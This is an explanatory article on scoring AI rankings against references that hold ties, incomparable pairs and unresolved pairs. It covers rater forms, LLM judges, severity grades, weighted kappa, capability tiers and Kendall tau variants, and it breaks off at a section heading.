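# Evaluating AI systems when the true answer is only a partial order

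## Ties, incomparable items and missing information

AI evaluation relies heavily on rankings. Researchers rank language models by benchmark score, experts rank answers by quality, and automatic evaluators (programs, often language models themselves, that grade outputs in place of people) produce rankings too. Researchers check such a ranking by comparing it with a reference, the human or expert judgments used as a proxy for the true answer. The comparison is simplest when the reference places every item strictly above or below every other. References often leave some pairs unordered, and how researchers treat those pairs can determine which ranking, or which AI system, scores best.

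Severity grades produce ties because the scale is coarse. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) found that expert translators' error-based scores were equal for 53% of English–German pairs of machine translations, mostly because neither translation had any errors. Capability tiers arise when the data support an order between groups of models but not within them. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, places GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 above GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 however the 250 doubtful comparisons out of 1,200 are resolved, but the order within each pair of models can change. Preference votes contain ties whenever voters may call two answers equal, and *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) records these in a separate table from wins. On a benchmark with several criteria, one model may lead on coding and another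 on safety, with no agreed way to weigh the two.

### Total, weak and partial orders

Take four imaginary models with scores out of 100 on two tests.

| Model | Coding | Safety | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| Birch | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| Cedar | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| Elm | 50 | 40 | 45 |

Coding scores alone rank the models Ash, Cedar, Birch, Elm. This is a total order, in which one of any two different models is always ahead. By mean score, Ash and Birch tie for first, followed by Cedar and then Elm. This is a weak order, a ranking with ties, which some papers call a bucket order or a partial ranking. If the evaluator instead puts one model ahead of another only when it scores higher on both tests, Ash is ahead of Cedar and all three are ahead of Elm, but Birch has no order with either Ash or Cedar. This is a partial order, a consistent, transitive set of "ahead of" relations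 that may leave some pairs without an order.

*Comparing and Aggregating Partial Orders with Kendall Tau Distances* (Brandenburg, Gleißner and Hofmeier, 2011) defines strict partial, weak and total orders by adding conditions in turn. In a strict partial order, nothing is ahead of itself, no two items are each ahead of the other, and if x is ahead of y and y is ahead of z, then x is ahead of z. A weak order also satisfies negative transitivity, which means that if x is ahead of y, any third item is behind x or ahead of y, or both. In a total order, every pair of items is also ordered. The both-tests rule violates negative transitivity, because Ash is ahead of Cedar but Birch is neither behind Ash nor ahead of Cedar.

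A Hasse diagram is the usual way to draw a partial order. Better items are placed higher, and a line joins two ordered items only when no other item ranks between them. Here, lines run up from Elm at the bottom to Cedar and Birch, and from Cedar to Ash. Ash and Elm need no direct line because the path through Cedar already implies their order. No upward path connects Birch with Ash or Cedar, which shows that Birch is not ordered relative to either.

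A linear extension is a total order that keeps every relation of a partial order and fills in the rest. This partial order has three:

- Ash, Cedar, Birch, Elm
- Ash, Birch, Cedar, Elm
- Birch, Ash, Cedar, Elm

So Birch can finish anywhere from first to third, and Elm is always last. Some distances between orders use these extensions, which takes a lot of computation because the number of extensions can grow exponentially with the number of items (Tibély, Pollner and Palla, 2016, *Partial order similarity based on mutual information*). Ten models with no order among them have 3,628,800 extensions.

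A pair of items is ordered if a chain of stated comparisons leads from one item to the other. Language models have been unreliable at finding these chains. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to pick one item as better even when the partial order left the pair open, for instance by counting how many items each one beat. GPT-5.2 and the open model OSS-120B made the opposite error, stopping the search too early and calling ordered pairs incomparable. Newer models may do better, but there is little reason to use a language model for this, because a few lines of ordinary code find the chains exactly.

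### Why a pair may have no order

Two items may be equal on the quality in question, and such a tie is a finding that affects how other pairs compare. If experts judge Ash and Birch equal, and Ash is ahead of Cedar, then Birch must be ahead of Cedar too. *Preference Reasoning in Matching Procedures* (2017), which deals with a French university admissions platform, makes the general point that stating indifference constrains the result more than stating incomparability does. Genuine ties also seem to be common when people have a way to express them. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021), an economics experiment that recovered people's preferences from choices of more than one option at a time, reports at least one tie between different options in 83% of the recovered preferences. Evaluators should record ties and expect a good ranking to reproduce them.

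Two items are incomparable when neither ranks above the other and they are not equal. The admissions paper's description of incomparability as a lack of information is too narrow. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that a choice can remain unsettled even when all the facts are known, if the difficulty is how to weigh different values. The scores also don't show whether two items are equal or incomparable. Ash and Birch are both Pareto optimal, meaning that no other model does better than either of them on one test without doing worse on the other. They are equal for a buyer who would trade one point of safety for one point of coding, but incomparable for a buyer who has no such exchange rate. Wang concludes that Pareto optimality cannot distinguish the two cases, so the evaluator has to ask the buyer. If the buyer finds the items incomparable, the evaluator should either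 leave the pair out of the score or publish a set of weights and accept that the weights created the order.

Items may also be labelled incomparable because the questionnaire left out a question. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020), which is about a notation for preferences that hold with all else equal, distinguishes two reasons why outcomes can lack an order. In the first case, nobody stated a preference about some feature, and asking the missing question fixes this. In the second, the preferences exist but nothing connects one feature with another, so someone needs to state how the features bear on each other.

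Finally, one model may be better than another while the data are too few to show which. Such a pair needs more data or should be marked "unresolved". To get a dependable reference order of models on AIME, a mathematics contest, *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) used 4,096 runs per problem for models that solved under 1% of the problems. Its final set still kept only models whose pairwise differences all held up at 95% confidence after a correction for the number of pairs. Repeated runs do not help when the order depends on the choice of questions. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, rescored models on the items that behaved most alike across model families. On four of five benchmarks, between 31% and 47% of the cross-family pairs originally within one percentage point swapped places, although the overall rankings changed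 little.

An unresolved pair should not be recorded as a tie. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) explains that a small enough evaluation cannot detect any difference, so failing to find one is not evidence of equality. To show equality, the evaluator declares a margin in advance and tests whether the difference is smaller than that, usually with two one-sided tests, one against each end of the margin. Suppose the margin is 5 points and two models answer 60% and 58% of their questions correctly, each on its own sample. With 100 questions per model, the 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −9 to +13 points, and the pair is unresolved. With 10,000 per model, it runs from about 0.9 to 3.1. One model is then measurably ahead, but the two are also equal within the margin, so the evaluator must decide beforehand which of these facts the reference will record. This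 happened in *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, where four models had a detectable gap between the languages of at most 4.8 points, well inside the stated margin of 10.

### Telling equal from incomparable

Equality is transitive, so if Ash equals Birch and Birch equals Cedar, then Ash equals Cedar. Under the both-tests rule, neither Ash and Birch nor Birch and Cedar can be ordered, but Ash beats Cedar, so at least one of the unordered pairs is not equal. An evaluator can search existing data for such triples, but finding none does not prove that every unordered pair is equal. If Cedar had scored 55 on coding, for example, Birch would have beaten it and the triple would have disappeared, but Ash and Birch would still be incomparable.

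Such triples occur in real measurements. In *Ranking with Ties based on Noisy Performance Data*, Sankaran, Karlsson and Bientinesi (2024) timed ten runs of each of ten variants of an algorithm. They counted one variant as faster than another only if the middle half of its times lay entirely below the middle half of the other's. Variant 1 tied with variant 3, and variant 3 tied with variant 4, but variant 1 was faster than variant 4. In a simulated case with the same pattern, they found three reasonable rankings, in which the top group held one, two or three programs.

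Noise is the cause here, since two running times are comparable in principle. A failure of transitivity therefore rules out exact equality but does not prove incomparability. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, traced a similar pattern to the limits of perception. If 401 cups of coffee range from one sugar cube to five, each with a hundredth of a cube more than the last, a drinker who cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups may still clearly prefer the first to the last. Human raters who cannot see small differences in quality will produce the same triples.

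The small-improvement test comes from philosophy and decision theory, and needs only two items and a slightly better version of one of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Leonard Savage hinted at the idea in 1954, and Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. In Joseph Raz's 1986 example, a person could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. Ruth Chang later named this the Small Improvement Argument.

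If Ash gains one point on each test, its scores rise to 81 and 61. Under the rule that one model beats another only by winning on both tests, the new Ash beats the old one but still doesn't beat Birch, so the old Ash and Birch were not equal. Under the mean, the new Ash leads Birch by 71 to 70, as it should if the two were really tied. With human raters, the improved version might be the same answer with one small error corrected. The raters first have to confirm that they prefer it to the original, and there must be enough votes to detect a real lead over the rival.

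Rater thresholds can also mislead here. Suppose raters notice only differences of 2 points or more on a single quality scale. Ash at 70 and Birch at 71.5 look equal to them. If Ash improves to 72, it beats the old Ash but still looks equal to Birch. The old Ash and Birch were not exactly equal, but they were comparable, with Birch slightly ahead. Larger improvements help distinguish this case from incomparability. Raters would see Ash pass Birch at 74, whereas under the both-tests rule Ash would have to gain more than 20 points in safety to beat Birch.

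Philosophers dispute how much the argument proves. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, objects that it cannot distinguish incomparability from vagueness in the word "better". This matters for evaluators because raters using a loose rubric such as "more helpful" may fail the test on a pair that a sharper rubric would order. The terminology also varies. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, counts two items as comparable if any positive relation holds between them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Chang's proposal that "on a par" is such a relation, distinct from better, worse and equal. Items on a par are neither ordered nor tied, so they can be scored as incomparable.

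### Counting the pairs

To score a ranking against a reference, the evaluator records how each one ranks every pair of items. Deutsch and colleagues count five kinds of result, using h for the human reference and m for the metric, which is the ranking under test.

| Reference | Ranking: Ash ahead | Ranking: tied | Ranking: Birch ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash ahead | C | T_m | D |
| Equal | T_h | T_hm | T_h |
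| Birch ahead | D | T_m | C |
| Incomparable or unresolved | left out | left out | left out |

C counts the pairs that the reference and the ranking put in the same order, and D counts the pairs they put in opposite orders. T_h counts pairs tied only in the reference, T_m counts pairs tied only in the ranking, and T_hm counts pairs tied in both. The bottom row is added for partial orders, and it is important to keep it separate from the row for equal items.

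The coding ranking of the four models is Ash, Cedar, Birch, Elm. The two-tier ranking ties Ash, Birch and Cedar and puts Elm below them. Both rankings cover the same six pairs of models.

| Reference | Ranking | C | D | T_h | T_m | T_hm | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | Coding | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean score | Two-tier | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Both tests, missing orders left out | Coding | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
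| Both tests, missing orders left out | Two-tier | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Both tests, missing orders filed as ties | Coding | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both tests, missing orders filed as ties | Two-tier | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Against the mean, C minus D is 3 for both rankings, so a statistic built on that difference can separate them only through its treatment of ties. Against the both-tests reference, the coding ranking gets all four ordered pairs right and the two-tier ranking gets three. But if the evaluator records the reference's two unordered pairs as ties, the two-tier ranking gets credit for tying them too. It then gets five of the six pairs right and the coding ranking gets four, so the two-tier ranking scores higher.

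## Recording severity grades, capability tiers and preferences

Recording two unordered pairs as ties changed which ranking of the four imaginary models scored best. Evaluators often make this kind of choice unknowingly when they write the question for raters. Raters cannot record a tie on a form with only two buttons, and a form with a single tie button combines several different judgments under one label.

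### Four ways to ask for a preference

Suppose raters compare Ash's and Birch's answers to 100 prompts. They find Ash better on 30 and Birch better on 20. On 15 prompts the answers are equally good, and on another 15 they are equally bad. On the remaining 20, Ash's answer is more accurate and Birch's is safer, so a rater could defend either choice.

| Raters' view | Prompts | Forced choice | Tie button | Tie and "both bad" buttons | Mark every defensible answer |
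|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash better | 30 | Ash | Ash | Ash | Ash |
| Birch better | 20 | Birch | Birch | Birch | Birch |
| Equally good | 15 | Ash or Birch | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| Equally bad | 15 | Ash or Birch | Tie | Both bad | Tie |
| Either is defensible | 20 | Ash or Birch | Probably tie | Probably tie | Ash and Birch |

Under forced choice, raters have to pick a winner in the 50 open cases. If they split them evenly, Ash wins by 55 to 45, and the only harm is a smaller relative margin. But if raters favour longer answers when in doubt, and Birch writes longer ones, Birch might collect 35 of the 50 and win by 55 to 45. With a tie button, the same raters put Ash ahead by 30 to 20. The evaluator couldn't detect the problem from the forced-choice data, because reluctant and firm votes are recorded in the same way.

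A tie button fixes this but is ambiguous unless the instructions define it. Raters may press it because the answers are equally good, because they cannot tell which is better, or because each answer is better in some respect. These are the tied, unresolved and incomparable pairs from the previous section. An evaluator who needs to separate them should add a "cannot compare" button and tell raters when to use it.

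A "both bad" button distinguishes ties between two bad answers from other ties. Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two anonymous answers, has offered one alongside its tie button. A "both bad" vote usually counts as an ordinary tie when ranking Ash and Birch, but it also helps identify the 15 prompts on which both models fail. However, a rater may press the button when both answers fail but one is clearly less bad, so that preference goes unrecorded. The form can avoid this by asking separately which answer is better and whether each one is acceptable.

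Letting raters mark every option they find defensible records the most about the order. With the options "Ash", "Birch" and "tie", a rater who finds the two answers equal marks only "tie", and one who sees a case for preferring either answer marks "Ash" and "Birch". Marking "Ash" and "tie" means that Ash is at least as good as Birch. This format takes more effort, though, and a rater in a hurry can mark every option.

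### When more than one rating is defensible

The same problem arises when raters grade one output at a time. The criteria may allow several readings, so a rater may find more than one rating reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, they examined how it affects the choice of a judge, a language model used as an automatic evaluator. Evaluators normally collect several human ratings per output, combine them into one label, and pick the judge that agrees best with these labels. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models, judges picked by agreement with forced-choice ratings, where raters must give a single answer, performed up to 31% worse than judges picked using ratings that allowed several answers.

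Suppose, for example, that people label 100 outputs as harmful or harmless. Of these, 40 are clearly harmful, 30 are clearly harmless, and 30 could defensibly get either label. If the form allows only one label, people call those last 30 harmless.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels on the 70 clear outputs | 60 | 70 |
| Label given to the 30 open outputs | Harmless | Harmful |
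| Matches with people's forced choices | 90 | 70 |
| Labels that people would accept | 90 | 100 |

Judge B never gives a label that people would reject, yet it loses by 20 points because it resolves open cases differently.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025 preprint) models forced-choice rating as O = F(Eθ). θ gives the shares of raters who, on careful reading, would accept only "harmful", only "harmless", or both. The matrix E accounts for their lapses in attention, and F describes which label they pick when they accept both. The evaluator sees only O, the final split of forced choices, and infinitely many values of θ fit the same split. If the split is 50–50, half the raters may accept only "harmful" and half only "harmless", or every rater may accept both and pick at random.

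The researchers varied this hidden part with a number β, the probability that a rater who picked the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. Suppose people call 20 of 100 outputs toxic, and their β is 0.3. They would also accept "toxic" for 24 of the other 80 outputs, so the label is defensible for 44. A judge with a β of 0.05 might make the same 100 forced choices but would accept the label for only 24 outputs. Its choices match people's perfectly, but its estimate of how many outputs a reasonable reader could find toxic is 20 points too low.

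The preprint covers eight of the models. The team ran each one ten times per item in both formats, which let them measure β directly. On a task about the fluency of summaries, β ranged from 0.1 to 0.53. The team then checked how well each judge would do at a later job, either deciding which outputs to block or estimating how many have some property. On the fluency task, GPT-3.5 Turbo came out best on one forced-choice measure, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 0.28 to the error in that estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1. On SNLI, however, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the same judge came out best on both the agreement measure and the later job.

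The existing datasets held only forced choices, so the researchers simulated the human response sets, assuming that people's β falls in the range measured in the judges. The 31% loss is therefore the worst case in a simulation, not the loss to expect on a typical task. The models are also old. Newer ones may make fewer errors on clear cases, but that alone would not make them resolve open cases as people do.

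Guerdan and colleagues advise defining a "maybe" or "tie" option on the rating form and instructing raters to use it whenever several answers are reasonable. Where that is impractical, raters should mark every reasonable answer, and the evaluator should compare how often people and the judge accept each one. If 60% of people accept "harmful" and 80% accept "harmless", while the judge's runs accept them 50% and 60% of the time, the squared error is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. A judge that always accepts both labels does worse, with an error of 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.20.

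For forced-choice data that already exist, they suggest collecting both kinds of rating on a small subset and using it to estimate F. In their simulations, 100 paired ratings worked almost as well as knowing F exactly. If that is impossible, they recommend comparing the full distribution of ratings instead of the majority label. Kullback–Leibler divergence was often the best measure, computed as Σ h log(h/j), where h and j are the shares of human and judge ratings on each option. Swapping h and j made it less reliable.

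### Where severity scales get their ties

Severity grades are ordered categories. A critical fault is worse than a major one, and a major fault is worse than a minor one, but the grades don't measure how much worse. Two cases with the same grade tie, so the chance that two randomly drawn cases tie is the sum of the squared shares of the grades. Adding grades lowers that chance only if raters use them. If 70% of cases are minor, 20% major and 10% critical, the chance of a tie is 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01, or 54%.

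*How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?* (Doostmohammadi, Holmström and Kuhlmann, 2024) shows the effect. Three people graded answers from 1 (significantly deficient) to 3 (completely proficient), and GPT-4 used the same three grades. On average, 55.7% of pairs tied in the human ratings and 52.4% in GPT-4's, compared with 10.4% for BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning that gives a continuous score.

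Combining raters' grades can also create or remove ties. Doostmohammadi and colleagues kept the grade that at least two of the three raters gave, and used 2 when all three differed. Under this rule, an answer graded 3, 3 and 1 beats one graded 3, 2 and 2, but the two tie if the grades are averaged, at 2.33. They chose the rule because it limits the effect of one eccentric rater. An evaluator should still store the individual grades so that others can try a different rule.

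Error-weighted scores also produce ties. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a protocol for judging translations, annotators mark each error and its severity, and a formula turns the marks into a score. A minor error generally costs 1 point and a major error 5, according to *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025). With these weights, a translation with at most two errors can score only 0, −1, −2, −5, −6 or −10, so good translations often get the same score. If 70% of each system's translations have no errors, and the errors fall independently, two systems' translations of the same text will tie at zero about 49% of the time.

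A tie at zero means annotators found nothing wrong with either translation, but a tie at a lower score can result from how errors are weighted. Two translations may tie at −5 because one has a single major error and the other has five minor ones, even though no annotator has judged them equal. If a major error subtracted 4 points instead of 5, the translation with the major error would rank higher, and at 6 points it would rank lower. Evaluators who keep the list of errors along with the total can check how much the ranking depends on the weights.

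The WMT25 task, an annual comparison of automatic translation evaluators, used a different protocol called Error Span Annotation for 14 of its 16 language pairs. Annotators still mark errors, but then set the overall score themselves on a slider from 0% (broken) through 33% (flawed) and 66% (good) to 100% (perfect). The slider yields far more distinct values, but a difference as small as 72 versus 71 may reflect only where the annotator stopped the mouse. Each translation got two human judgments, so anyone using the data can check how large a gap between two translations must be before the second judgment usually confirms it.

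The choice of material also affects the share of ties. The WMT25 organisers limited human evaluation to the half of the inputs that systems had translated most differently, to avoid paying people to annotate near-identical outputs. This makes sense for telling systems apart, but the share of ties in such a reference is a poor guide to the share in ordinary text.

### Language models as severity graders

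In one part of WMT25, automatic systems had to find the errors in a translation and grade each as major or minor. Lavie and colleagues compared the answers with human annotations character by character and scored them using F1, the harmonic mean of precision (how much of what the system marked was right) and recall (how much of what people marked the system found). A correctly located error with the wrong severity earned half credit. Automatic systems still fell well short of people in finding errors and grading their severity, and results varied widely between languages.

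Giving half credit for the wrong severity can hide the difference between misjudging an error's severity and marking only part of it. Suppose human annotators mark 12 characters as a major error. One system marks the same 12 characters as minor, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. Another marks only 4 of the 12 but correctly calls them major, so its precision is 1, its recall is one third, and its F1 is also 0.5. Under MQM's weights, the first system would deduct 1 point, while the second would deduct 5, as the annotators did. Anyone who uses the output to decide which translations need repair should report severity errors separately.

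A model's grading also depends on whether it can see a correct answer. In the 2024 study by Doostmohammadi and colleagues, GPT-4 with a correct answer to refer to ranked 81% of English answer pairs the same way people did, counting shared ties. Without one, it matched people on only 62% and graded too generously. GPT-4 is long out of date, but any grader is worth checking for the same error, which on a severity scale means rating serious faults as mild.

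### Giving near misses partial credit

Exact agreement treats every wrong grade alike. Weighted kappa counts distant misses more heavily and compares the total with what chance would produce:

κ_w = 1 − (Σ w_ij O_ij) / (Σ w_ij E_ij), with w_ij = (i − j)² / (k − 1)²

O_ij is the number of cases graded i in the reference and j by the grader. E_ij is the number expected by chance, which is the reference's total for grade i times the grader's total for grade j, divided by the number of cases. There are k grades, and the weights are quadratic because the distance between grades is squared. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

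In an example with 100 cases, the reference assigns 25 to each of four grades: negligible, minor, major and critical. Two graders, Near and Far, each match the reference on 80 cases. Near calls 10 major cases critical and 10 critical cases major, missing by one grade each time. Far calls 10 negligible cases critical and 10 critical cases negligible, missing by three. Both use each grade 25 times, so the average squared distance expected by chance is 2.5, or 250 over 100 cases. The observed total is 20 × 1² = 20 for Near and 20 × 3² = 180 for Far. Quadratic weighted kappa divides both the observed and expected totals by (k − 1)², where k is the number of grades. This cancels out, leaving 1 − 20/250 = 0.92 for Near and 1 − 180/250 = 0.28 for Far.

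| Measure | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Kappa without weights | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Kappa with linear weights | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Kappa with quadratic weights | 0.92 | 0.28 |

Linear weights use the distance between grades instead of its square. Choosing weights means judging how harmful each miss is. Quadratic weights make a three-grade miss nine times as bad as a one-grade miss, and they treat confusing negligible with minor as equal to confusing major with critical. Readers cannot interpret a reported "weighted kappa" unless the paper names the weights.

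### Merging grades

Evaluators sometimes merge adjacent grades because raters confuse them or because one grade is rare. In the example, merging major and critical removes all of Near's errors. This can change the winner if the comparison includes another grader, Mild, which calls 5 negligible cases minor and 5 minor cases negligible but gets everything else right. Mild's 10 errors remain after the merge.

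| Grader | Matches, four grades | Quadratic kappa | Matches after merging | Quadratic kappa after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 80 | 0.92 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Far | 80 | 0.28 | 80 | 0.42 |
| Mild | 90 | 0.96 | 90 | 0.93 |

Mild is the best grader on the four-grade scale, but Near is the best on the three-grade scale. Far also improves from 0.28 to 0.42 without changing any grades, because its worst misses now span two steps instead of three. Merging can also lower a grader's kappa. Near's would have fallen to 0.80 if the evaluator had merged minor with major instead. Merging major and critical also changes the reference, raising the number of tied pairs of cases from 1,200 to 1,825 out of 4,950.

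Merging two grades is reasonable when both lead to the same action, for instance when the same team handles major and critical faults within the same deadline. The evaluator should decide whether to merge before seeing any grader's results, and should keep the original grades, because nobody can split a merged category without them.

### Under-grading and over-grading

Quadratic weights are symmetric, so they penalize calling a critical case major as much as calling a major case critical. Suppose two more graders rate the same 100 cases. Under calls 10 critical cases major, and Over calls 20 major cases critical. Under has more exact matches, 90 against 80, and a higher quadratic kappa, 0.96 against 0.93. But if a missed critical case is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and a false alarm counts as one unit of harm, Under's errors total 100 units and Over's total 20. Under's errors do less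 harm than Over's only when a missed critical case is less than twice as bad as a false alarm.

The ratio depends on how the grades are used. If a person reviews everything marked critical, over-grading takes up some of their time, while under-grading may let a dangerous fault through. Over-grading does more harm when reviewers are already overloaded, because extra false alarms can delay their response to real emergencies. An evaluator who can estimate the harm from each kind of error can use those estimates in place of w_ij in the formula for kappa, with one value for over-grading and another for under-grading. Publishing the full table of reference grades against assigned grades lets readers redo the calculation with values that suit their own situation.

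### Capability tiers

Developers' safety frameworks also use ordered categories, with thresholds instead of grades. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three areas in which a model could create risks of severe harm: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (August 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the framework. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published in November 2026, still assesses models against the High and Critical thresholds in the same three areas.

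Within one area, the thresholds rank models. OpenAI had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High for cybersecurity. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was its first model to reach Critical. A model at that level, if suitably equipped, can find unknown vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. Astra therefore ranks above GPT-5.6 Sol in cybersecurity. Two models at the same level may still differ considerably in capability.

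The basis for a level is also worth recording. In August, OpenAI concluded only that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. More tests then led it to assign the Critical level. A level that has not been ruled out may justify the same precautions as one that has been reached, but in a reference order it is unresolved.

The labels shared across areas are misleading. High in biology and High in cybersecurity describe different abilities, and the framework gives no way to convert one into the other. The required precautions also differ. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, explains that High in either area triggers security controls and, for public release, safeguards against misuse. High in cybersecurity probably also triggers safeguards against misaligned behaviour when OpenAI uses the model internally on a large scale.

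EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) gives the levels of OpenAI's two newest models. The table adds an imaginary model, Yew, and three ways of turning levels into points. Each way lists the points for below High, High and Critical, in that order.

| Model | Biological and chemical | Cybersecurity | Self-improvement | Total with 0, 1, 2 | Total with 0, 1, 3 | Total with 0, 2, 3 |
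|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | High | Critical | High | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | High | Critical | Below High | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Yew | High | High | High | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Astra's level is at least as high as the others' in every area, so it has the highest total whichever points the evaluator uses. Sol is ahead of Yew in cybersecurity and behind it in self-improvement. The framework does not rank these two overall, but their totals can tie or put either one ahead, depending on the points the evaluator made up. A reference built from such tiers should keep one column per area and mark Sol and Yew as incomparable overall.

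## Scoring a ranking when the reference contains ties

Severity grades and the capability levels within one area are both weak orders. Scoring a ranking against such a reference requires deciding how much the ties should count, and the standard measures count them differently.

Deutsch and colleagues illustrate the problem with two rankings, m1 and m2, of six items. The numbers can be read as error points, so 0 is best.

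| | Scores of the six items | C | D | T_h | T_m | T_hm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 | | | | | |
| m1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| m2 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

m1 reproduces the four-way tie but swaps the last two items. m2 gets every ordered pair right, but it also puts the four equal items in an order that the reference doesn't have. So m1 makes one mistake in 15 pairs. m2 makes either none or six, depending on whether an invented order counts as a mistake.

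### Correlations

Maurice Kendall introduced tau in 1938 as (C − D)/N, where C is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, D is the number they put in opposite orders, and N = n(n − 1)/2 is the total number of pairs among n items. Later coefficients change this formula to handle ties. In the table, k is the number of distinct values in whichever ranking has fewer.

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers | m1 | m2 |
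|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau-a | (C − D) / N | What tau should we expect if the ties hide an unknown order? | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| tau-b | (C − D) / √((C + D + T_h)(C + D + T_m)) | How well do the strict judgments match, given how many each side makes? | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| tau-c | 2(C − D) / (n²(k − 1)/k) | How large is the surplus, compared with the most that k evenly filled grades allow? | 0.58 | 0.75 |
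| Goodman–Kruskal gamma | (C − D) / (C + D) | Among pairs that both sides order, how far do agreements outnumber reversals? | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| tau_x | (C + T_hm − D) / N | How well do the rankings agree if a shared tie is an agreement and a one-sided tie is half a reversal? | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Pairwise accuracy with ties | (C + T_hm) / N | What share of pairs does the ranking get right, ties included? | 0.93 | 0.60 |

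Tau-a, tau-c and gamma prefer m2, tau-b puts the two almost level, and tau_x and accuracy prefer m1 by a wide margin.

Tau-a divides by the total number of pairs, including tied ones. *The Definition of a New Correlation Variant for Rankings With Ties*, a bachelor's thesis (Gazeel, 2025), explains that the result equals the average of ordinary tau over every way of breaking the ties. The reference's four tied items have 24 possible orders. Depending on which is true, m2's tau is between 0.20 and 1.00, with a mean of 0.60. An exact copy of the reference, ties included, would also get 0.60, so tau-a cannot distinguish it from m2.

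Gamma drops every pair that is tied in either the ranking or the reference. It gives m2 a perfect score, and it would also give one to a ranking that put the worst item last and tied the other five. Anyone who reports gamma should therefore also report how many pairs it counts.

Tau-b divides by the geometric mean of the number of pairs the reference orders and the number the ranking being scored orders. The reference and m1 each order 9 pairs, so m1 scores 7/9, or 0.778. Since m2 orders all 15, it scores 9/√(9 × 15), or 0.775. SciPy, a widely used Python library, computes tau-b by default, so an evaluator may well report it without having chosen it.

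Deutsch and colleagues omit a factor of 2 from the formula for tau-c, which Alan Stuart proposed in 1953, and so give 0.29 for m1 and 0.38 for m2. SciPy's documentation includes the factor, as does Signorell's documentation of a tau-c function for the statistics language R. The factor is needed because, without ties, k equals n and tau-c should reduce to tau-a, but if the 2 is missing, two identical rankings score only 0.5. The error halves every value, so it doesn't change which ranking scores higher, but it makes tau-c look far lower than the other coefficients.

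Signorell recommends tau-c when the two scales have different numbers of values. Even with the right formula, tau-c reaches 1 only if the items are spread evenly over the k grades. The reference here has groups of four, one and one, so a perfect copy of it gets 0.75, the same as m2. In *Stuart's tau measure of effect size for ordinal variables*, Berry, Johnston and colleagues introduced a resampling method for norming the coefficient properly.

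Only tau_x and accuracy give credit for ties that the ranking shares with the reference. Deutsch and colleagues recommend accuracy because it is easy to explain; for example, m1 gets 93% of the pairs right. They also split it into separate measures for ties and for ordered pairs. The recall of ties, T_hm/(T_hm + T_h), is 1 for m1 and 0 for m2. The precision of orderings, C/(C + D + T_h), is 0.89 for m1 and 0.60 for m2. The separate measures show that m2 misses every tie in the reference, which its overall accuracy of 0.60 does not show.

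A ranking without ties can score at most 0.60 on accuracy or tau_x against this reference, because it gets all six tied pairs wrong. Automatic evaluators that output decimals almost never produce ties, so a fair comparison first needs a tie threshold, the score difference below which two outputs count as tied.

### Distances and the cost of a missed tie

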